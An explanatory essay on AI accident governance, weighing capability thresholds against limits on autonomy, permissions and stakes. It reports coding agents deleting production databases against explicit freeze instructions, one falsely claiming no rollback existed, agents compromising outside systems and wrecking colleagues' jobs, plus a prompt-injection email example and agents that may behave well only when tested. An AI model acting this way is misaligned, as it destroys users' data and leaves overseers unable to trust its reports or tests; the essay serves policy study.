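# Governing AI accident risk: limits on capability compared with limits on autonomy and stakes

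## What is an AI accident, and what can a rule limit to prevent one?

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes through error or overreach while pursuing a legitimate task, and that neither its developer nor its user intended. A rule meant to prevent such accidents can limit how capable the system is. It can also limit the system's use by restricting how independently it acts, what it may access or change, and how much harm a single error can do.

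In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application on Replit. Replit is a browser-based service where a customer describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. An *agent* is an AI system that works toward a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running commands or editing files. After nine days the agent deleted the application's production database, which held its live data. By SaaStr's count, the database contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

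Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, declaring a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. A standing instruction file in the project also required explicit permission for every change, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, which draws on Lemkin's screenshots. The agent still ran a database command. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent generated an apology stating that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. This explanation deserves little weight, because language models produce plausible accounts of their own behaviour on request, and this one also stated falsely that no rollback could restore the data, which was much easier to check. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

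So the records came back, and the lasting cost was time and a good deal of trust. (The entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, still mentions significant data loss, which fits the first day better than the outcome.)

### What the agent could do, and what it could reach

*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, as measured by tests. The relevant capability here was writing and running database commands, which Lemkin was paying for. It is hard to see how an agent without the ability to delete a table could still build applications that use databases.

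*Permissions* are the tools, data, accounts and actions that people have given a system access to. Replit's agent had direct access to the production database because Replit applications at that time used a single database for testing and for live data, which SaaStr's team had not realised. The freeze was an instruction, not a permission. The model processed it as text along with everything else, and nothing in the software enforced it. Lemkin concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on coding agents inside companies, distinguishes an agent's mandate, roughly what someone has asked it to do, from its authority, which is what its credentials let it do. Replit's agent had the authority to delete the database, even though doing so was outside its mandate.

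*Deployment autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person's involvement in a given use. Replit's agent ran commands without waiting for anyone to confirm them, and customers had no planning-only mode where they could discuss changes without the risk that the agent would make them.

*Stakes* are how much harm an error could do in a given use, which depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. In Lemkin's case, the stakes were lower than they first looked because he could roll back the database. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The two agents made much the same error, but a usable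 copy of the data survived only in Lemkin's case.

*Oversight* is any check, by a person or a machine, that can stop, correct or reverse a system's action. The rollback qualifies, but Lemkin's instructions in capital letters do not, because they could not stop the system.

Security engineers already work with a similar division. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, traces damaging actions by AI agents to three root causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In its main example, an assistant summarises someone's email. If the assistant's plug-in can also send messages, a malicious incoming email can make the assistant forward private data. The developer can guard against this without changing the model, by choosing a plug-in that only reads mail, logging in with read-only access, or making the user press "send"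 on every message. Practitioners have since moved excessive agency from sixth to third on OWASP's list of threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

This idea predates language-model agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested that the owners of a cleaning robot might prefer it never to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it didn't plan to use the water there. They also observed that a system that only makes recommendations has fairly limited potential for harm, whereas one that directly controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct.

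### Accident, misuse or misalignment

The definition of an accident excludes misuse, because somebody wants the harm, as when a hacker asks a system for help attacking a power station. It also excludes harm that a system pursues for its own ends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates these cases by who intended or knew about the harm. In misuse, the user intends the harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that it is causing harm. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line, without knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes an outage.

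Other authors define accidents more broadly. Amodei and colleagues included cases in which a system exploits a badly written objective, which many researchers would now call misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes mistakes by developers. In its example, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward during an OpenAI training run for GPT-2, an early language model, and the model learned to write maximally offensive text while the researchers slept. A definition that covers only what a system does on a legitimate task would exclude this case.

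Overreach by an agent lies near the border between accident and misalignment, and the Replit case is an awkward example of it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action, roughly, as one that the user did not authorise, explicitly or by implication, and that changes something or reads something sensitive. In one of its scenarios, a user asks for a small folder to be tidied. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the only backup of a set of production credentials along with the rubbish. The paper treats this as a problem of authorisation rather than a failure of capability, since the agent completes the task. Such behaviour is easy to provoke. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents with instructions for infrastructure work that left the scope unclear. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong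 objects, went further than it should have, or both. The instructions were vague by design, so these are not error rates for ordinary work.

But the instructions given to Replit's agent banned changes, so it did not have to guess. Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing a reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. By that definition, the deletion looks more like misalignment. The agent may instead have failed to connect the command with the ban, or with live data, in which case the deletion was a mistake. Public accounts of the case are not enough to tell which it was.

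*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. The paper also describes recent working definitions, from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, that class unauthorised behaviour as misalignment whether or not harm follows. Replit's agent was misaligned by those definitions. The event was also an accident by the definition of an AI accident, which depends on what the developer and user intended and on whether the task was legitimate. "Accident" seems the more natural description, because nothing in the record suggests that the agent had any goal except finishing the job.

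The choice of label does not matter much for prevention. A separate development database would have protected Lemkin's records under either label, and OWASP's definition of excessive agency applies whatever causes the model to malfunction. The label matters more when a system tries to get around its limits, because a barrier that stops an agent's mistakes may not stop attempts to bypass it.

### Expected accident loss

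How much harm should someone expect from a given use of an AI system? Start with the number of actions the system takes. Multiply by the share of them that are harmful errors, then by the share of those errors that oversight misses, then by the average loss from each missed error. In symbols:

R = N × p × (1 − q) × L

R is the expected accident loss, N the number of actions, p the error rate, q the catch rate (the share of harmful errors that oversight stops before they take effect), and L the loss per missed error.

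In an example with invented figures, an agent takes 1,000 actions, and 2 percent of them, or 20, are harmful errors. Oversight catches half of these errors, and the 10 it misses cost $1,000 each, or $10,000 in total.

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) × $1,000 = $10,000

Halving N, p or L would reduce the loss to $5,000, as would raising the catch rate from 50 to 75 percent. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor can offset a bad value in another. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* describes three developers on one team who had switched off the step in which a person approves each command, in environments that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents then deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so nothing of value was lost. Human approval was catching nothing, but the loss was zero because L was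 zero. The paper warns that another task could have ended differently with exactly the same settings.

Rollbacks and backups are a form of oversight, but in the formula they lower L rather than raise q, because they act after the error has taken effect. Replit's rollback belongs under L, as does the PocketOS backup that the agent deleted along with the original.

The other is that L is an average, so it doesn't show how much losses vary from one error to the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine of the ten missed errors cost $100 each and the tenth costs $9,100. The average is still $1,000 and the total still $10,000. But a rule that blocks only the expensive kind of action removes 91 percent of the loss by stopping one missed error in ten, while a rule that halves the number of $100 errors saves only $450.

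In practice, the factors also affect one another, though the formula treats them as independent. People give more work, and riskier work, to a system that errs less often, so a lower p may raise N and L. The factors can also be hard to separate in experiments. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials across four coding products. One model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, overreached in 1.1 percent of runs in the product with the lowest rate and in 27.7 percent in the product with the highest. The product that stops to ask before continuing had the low rates. Such trials measure overreach that went ahead, which is p × (1 − q), and because the products differ in other ways too, the whole gap cannot be attributed to the asking. Switching models within a single product also changed the rate, by up to 15.9 percentage points.

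### Which factor each rule acts on

| What the rule limits | Factor | What it could have meant for Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | p | Tests of how often the agent errs or oversteps, before release |
| Deployment autonomy | q | A person confirms any command that deletes data |
| Permissions | N and L | The agent can reach only a development database |
| Stakes | L | No live records in the application until someone has tested the backups |

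Capability tests relate to p less simply than the table suggests. Developers already set capability thresholds, which are tested levels of ability at which extra safeguards begin. A threshold does not itself make errors rarer, and a capability ceiling, a level that systems may not exceed, could make them more common. Shah and colleagues reason that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so making systems more capable is a major part of the remedy. The tests also have to account for damage done along the way. Ordinary coding benchmarks score whether the agent finished the task, and as Qu and colleagues point out, an agent that destroys credentials in the process can still get full marks.

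Limits on autonomy act on q by putting a person or a program between the agent's decision and its effect, and several frameworks grade autonomy into levels for this purpose. Permissions act earlier, by restricting which actions the agent can take. An agent with read-only access cannot delete anything, which lowers N for dangerous actions, and its mistakes affect less, which lowers L. OWASP also recommends rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent can take in a given period, so that someone has time to notice a problem.

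The remedies for mistakes that Shah and colleagues list correspond closely to the terms of the formula. Better capabilities lower p, and keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings lowers L. "Shields", programs that verify an action before it takes effect, raise q. Staged deployment, which moves a system into higher-stakes settings only as its developers find and fix problems, keeps N and L small while p is still uncertain.

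Replit's announced fixes mostly changed how the system was used, and none made the agent less capable. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions that connect to the development database. One fix was meant to change p: Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that the agent would be less likely to misinform a customer about backups.

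That is one company's response to one accident. Anyone writing rules must still decide whether to limit the system or its use. The advantage of limiting the system is that the rule applies once, at the developer, before thousands of customers connect the product to things the developer has never seen. Limits on use depend on each of those customers, and SaaStr's team did not know that its test and live databases were the same. But Shah and colleagues hold that a system's potential for mistakes, unlike its alignment, cannot be judged by examining the model, because it depends on where people use it. Error rates are also still too high for a rule to rely on p alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. The case for capability limits depends heavily on two empirical questions,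 which are whether p will keep falling as systems improve and whether the other three factors will stay the same as it does.

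## How do capability limits work, and what speaks for them?

A capability ceiling is a limit that nobody may pass, unlike a capability threshold, which developers may pass if they take on extra duties. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses "red lines" for what amounts to a ceiling, meaning abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

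Leading developers limit themselves with thresholds, which a model can reach and still be released. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The company released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A ceiling at that level would have prevented Astra's release or its development.

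### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI had named severe harm from cyberattacks as the danger. Nobody can measure that harm directly in a model, so the company chose an ability to stand for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level. The model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Google set the levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in a similar way. It traced the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and looked for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one.

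Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain untrusted code, and ran commands on the host machine.

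Comparing such results with the definition takes judgement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it treated that doubt as enough to act on. Google builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which should flag a model before it reaches the critical level. Anthropic once required a sixfold margin in effective computing power, but dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure.

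Some thresholds are harder to test than those for hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI that automates research, which a model can meet by doubling the pace of AI progress. That means two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly gain would have to become 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in July and acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define in measurable terms. The previous version of the policy had a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, which was also hard to test. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its newest model did not cross that threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

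The last step is to add safeguards or hold back, and OpenAI did some of each. In August it paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, isolated the test environments, restricted network and tool access, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

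Most of these measures limit how Astra is used. Isolation and restricted tools limit its permissions, and the monitors provide oversight. The capability test determined when these measures should begin and how strict they should be, but it did not make Astra less capable. So limiting the system and limiting its use overlap, at least where the limit on the system is a threshold.

### Which dangers the frameworks name

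All three developers restrict their thresholds to extreme harm. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risk, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new risks of severe harm. Google's framework covers severe risks and, since April 2026, some "significant" risks at lower levels of ability.

| Developer | Dangers with thresholds | Nearest approach to accidents |
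|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon; new kinds; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Sabotage, even inadvertent, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Unauthorised actions by a model with Critical hacking ability |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Misalignment that could cause significant or severe harm |

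The list does not include ordinary accidents. The agents that deleted the databases of Lemkin and PocketOS would not have crossed any threshold, because the harm was far too small and deleting a table takes no rare ability. Anthropic and Google both point to separate policies for other risks. OpenAI came closest to a category for accidents with "long-range autonomy", but its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists this among research topics that do not yet meet the criteria for a threshold.

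Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems differs from the others. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two conditions describe the system's position in an organisation, so Anthropic labels the column "capability or usage threshold". A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

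### When a developer holds back

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

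Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that cross the automated-research threshold, it commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are behind theirs. It remains free to pause at other times and writes that it would strongly consider doing so. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may also consider that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.

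The reasoning makes sense for a single company, but a threshold that loosens when rivals are careless weakens protection when the public needs it most. This is the usual argument for putting such limits into law.

### How the state laws choose whom to cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

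The two numbers determine which companies must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They don't measure what a model can do. California leaves each large developer to define its own capability thresholds in its framework. The revenue test spares small firms the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model from the heavier duties.

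California's law also focuses on disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a certain kind. An agent that ruined a thousand small businesses in separate incidents would not meet that definition.

The federal government has gone further once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had proposed voluntary early access for the government and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice. The export controls acted as a ceiling on capability for those 19 days. Developers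 can't test their models against a ceiling imposed by order unless the level of ability is published beforehand.

### The case for limiting the system

Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies do it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that severe risks could come largely from a few decisions by those companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A regulator can plausibly examine each of those decisions, but not every session in which a customer uses an agent.

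A capability test can also come before any accident. People often learn which permission was too broad from the accident it caused, as Replit did before it separated its databases. That is tolerable if somebody can reverse the harm, but it is a terrible way to learn about irreversible harm.

A capability limit, unlike rules for customers, also applies inside the developer's own laboratory. In the weeks before the Astra announcement, OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This was also an accident, and no customer was involved. Anthropic expects its threshold for misaligned systems to matter first within AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors.

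The Hugging Face incident slightly weakens the argument from timing, however. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer, and it attributes the slowdown to both the incident and Astra's early test results. So some of the caution came after harm. OpenAI also believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the incident. If so, tighter conditions on the agents' use would have been enough, without limiting their capability.

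The argument I would expect a defender of capability limits to press hardest concerns uses that nobody foresaw.

Google treats a model below all its capability thresholds as acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. If it does lack them, it lacks them in every product, including ones that no rule-writer foresaw, whereas a rule about permissions has to anticipate each account or tool the model might use. The argument is strongest for harms that require rare abilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen. It is weaker for most accidents, such as wiping a disk, because a system well below every threshold can still cause them.

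### A ceiling for systems that tests cannot clear

Every threshold depends on a test that people can run safely and trust. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that no such test exists for long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. An agent that learns to maximise a reward has a reason to stop people from withholding it, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed.

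Testing would not settle whether a particular agent is dangerous. An agent that can tell it is in a test can behave well until the test is over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent may give it a real opportunity to do harm. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and should control the resources needed to build them.

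Later events have made the worry about testing look reasonable. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always make the case for safety, partly because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's results after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets nearby to see whether they would attack the targets instead of doing the tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI thinks Astra is better behaved, and that may be true, but Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that a model that recognised the trap would get the same score.

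If testing cannot show which agents are too capable, regulators enforcing the proposal would have to estimate capability from something else, such as the computing power used in training. They would also have to define "long-term". Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is now an ordinary stage in training commercial agents, so a broad definition could forbid much of the industry's current work, while a narrow one could miss the systems that Cohen and colleagues fear. The proposal is also aimed at agents that deliberately pursue a goal against people's wishes, but an agent with a short planning horizon can still do damage by misreading an instruction.

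### Ability is only a proxy for risk

Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with thresholds based on computing power and on risk itself. They recommend computing power only as a first filter because it is easy to check early but is a very imperfect guide to risk. Thresholds based on risk itself would be ideal. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A comparable rule for AI accidents would directly cap the expected accident loss, R.

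Nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to base decisions directly on those estimates. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and it is a better guide to risk than computing power is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They also note that it is unclear whether the thresholds companies have chosen keep risk at an acceptable level.

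Capability can be a very poor guide to accident risk. In a hypothetical example, two customers each have the same model perform 1,000 actions, of which 1 percent are harmful errors, and oversight catches half of those errors. One customer uses the model to draft notices, where a missed error costs $10. The other lets it run a live database, where a missed error costs $10,000. The expected losses are $50 and $50,000, and testing the model could not reveal this difference because both customers use the same one. It is also unclear whether greater capability raises or lowers accident risk, so a single capability limit may not separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

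### Ability can grow after the test

A model's tested ability is also not fixed. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe "non-model gains", improvements that do not come from advances in the underlying model. They divide them by source:

- **Added computation.** A model can do better if it spends more computing power on each problem. With one such technique, a small model called Qwen3-4B matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini.
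- **Tools and surrounding software.** Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day.
- **Restricted assets.** A government might combine a model with classified data or specialised hardware that the developer never had. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have.

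These gains cost little compared with training a new model, and once somebody finds a good arrangement of tools, others can copy it. A developer who tests before release has to guess what thousands of outsiders will build. Open and stolen models make the problem worse because the developer cannot update the safeguards on them.

Accident prevention treats the second and third sources as permissions, through which a customer grants an agent tools, data and hardware. So a company that connects an agent to its production systems may change what the agent can do as well as what it can damage, and the developer's test results cover neither change.

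One reply is that the underlying model still limits what added tools can achieve. Most of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so the developer remains the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this and want to supplement rules on models, not replace them. They argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level with added tools, even if the best results still require the best models. Developers can also test more realistically. Google already gives its models extra software and computing power during evaluations, and Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of searching for its absolute limit. This makes the test more informative, but no developer can try every combination, and developers also need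 to retest after release.

### Several kinds of threshold

Experts had largely accepted the need for a mixture before most of these examples existed. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 specialists to a survey in September and October 2024, and 166 responded to up to 98 statements each. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. One might be used to decide whether a system needs closer scrutiny, another whether it needs more safeguards, and another whether development should pause. They also agreed that not every threshold has to concern the model, and that different types should use different measures, including capability, computing power, estimates of harm, the setting in which people use the system, and its level of autonomy.

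Participants widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that governments should be able to enforce them. Many worried about conflicts of interest, since a company that assesses its own model has an incentive to find it below the threshold. Participants agreed that a company should disclose when it crosses a threshold, but did not agree on what else it should do.

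The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues did not ask this directly, and they acknowledge that reading 98 statements about thresholds may have given participants the impression that thresholds were desirable. Some participants still volunteered doubts, mostly because the methods for measuring risk and capability were immature.

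## Do accidents become more or less likely as AI systems grow more capable?

The evidence that more capable AI systems cause more accidents is mixed, which makes capability limits harder to defend. On the same tasks, newer agents break rules less often than older ones, so the error rate p is probably falling. But people let agents work for longer and with fewer checks, and the strongest models' errors can do more damage.

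In the formula R = N × p × (1 − q) × L, halving the error rate p reduces the expected loss R only if the product of the other three terms grows by less than a factor of two. Researchers have measured some of these terms separately, usually in different systems.

### How often agents err

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a simulated airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

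Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions, because consistency matters for accidents and an average success rate doesn't measure it. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks is much easier to manage than one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The full consistency measure also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

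The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well performance holds up when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or the data arrive in a different format. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

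Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The scoring may also contribute, because a model's consistency score falls from 1 to 0.04 when it improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five. Smaller models' consistency therefore does not show that they are safer. The result does suggest that an agent is hardest to predict when it is partway to mastering a task, which is also when a successful trial run may tempt someone to rely on it.

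Harmful actions are scored separately. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and checks it against a list of rules. On τ-bench, it looks for agents that changed a booking without authorisation, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer persuade them to ignore a policy. One measure is the share of tasks with no violation. Another weights the worst violation in each task that has one, at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Multiplying the frequency of violations by their severity gives a measure of risk, much like p × L.

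Rabanser and colleagues leave this measure out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe among many good runs. The finding of slow progress therefore doesn't cover violations, which were markedly less frequent in recent models. Each developer's most capable models complied best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind involved wrong amounts of money.

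This is the best evidence that p falls as models improve, but it provides little information about severe errors. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. An error that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only about a 12 percent chance of appearing in a sample that small. The study also used only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, and the judging model can make mistakes.

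It is also unclear whether ability itself caused the improvement. Violations and overconfidence fell while consistency hardly changed, so Rabanser and colleagues suspect, but cannot confirm, that developers deliberately trained models to reduce the first two. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of human-rights scenarios, gives some reason to doubt that safety improves automatically with ability. It reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the harm score, where higher is safer, by 0.09. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models tested, yet its harm score barely exceeded that of Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. These scenarios are quite different from an agent deleting files, but the two studies together suggest that p may fall mainly for the errors developers work on.

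### Errors that do not repeat

The kind of error also changes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can come from bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, or from variance, the scatter between attempts. One study calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In every task and frontier model the study measured, this share grew as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

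Model size had a less uniform effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to sometimes resemble industrial accidents, with unpredictable misbehaviour more likely than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

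The number of scattered errors can fall even as their share of all errors grows. If, to use invented figures, total error falls from 10 to 4 while the scattered share rises from 40 to 60 percent, scattered error falls from 4 to 2.4. But the scattered errors that remain are hard to find. A mistake that an agent makes every time will show up in testing, where the developer can fix or block it, while a scattered one may not appear until the agent is working on a customer's database. Running the task again often corrects a scattered error, but it doesn't undo a deletion.

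The frontier models in these experiments, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. Longer tasks have become much more common since then, so the finding about length is probably the most important now.

### Rarer errors with larger consequences

As AI systems grow more capable, accidents may become less frequent but more severe. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. The system card describes a uniquely low rate of reckless or destructive actions, but adds that these actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models.

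In one case, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. According to excerpts from the card, the model took down everyone's similar evaluations along with it, despite specific warnings to be careful. The request was ordinary, but the damage was large because the model also had access to other people's jobs.

Anthropic explains the pattern with an analogy, which the Institute for Security and Technology quotes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, despite making fewer mistakes, because nobody hires the novice for the hardest climbs. Similarly, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin and, in the same document, said it probably has the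 greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far.

This evidence is limited. The company was judging its own model, and it counted only a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. It gave no distribution of losses to support the description "more dramatic". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. That rating covers only part of accident risk, because it includes harm that arises as a side effect of a misaligned action but excludes "honest mistakes".

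The incidents also show that a low measured p can be misleading. Anthropic had held the model back from agentic work for 24 hours of alignment tests before using it more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic says the tests missed it partly because very long tasks are difficult to simulate and partly because the worst behaviour is rare.

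Later releases have also improved unevenly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially. But the Mythos 5 system card reports that the model did slightly worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and still sometimes acted recklessly.

### More freedom for agents

Exposure grows partly because agents take more actions on harder work. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on GAIA's harder questions than on its easy ones. But people make most of the decisions about exposure.

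Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers unusually direct data on those decisions. The researchers followed whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sampled 998,481 individual tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. A tool call is one action with a piece of software, such as running a command or sending a message.

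Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and "longest" here means the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so autonomy grew only in the most ambitious uses. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and newcomers gave the agent smaller jobs.

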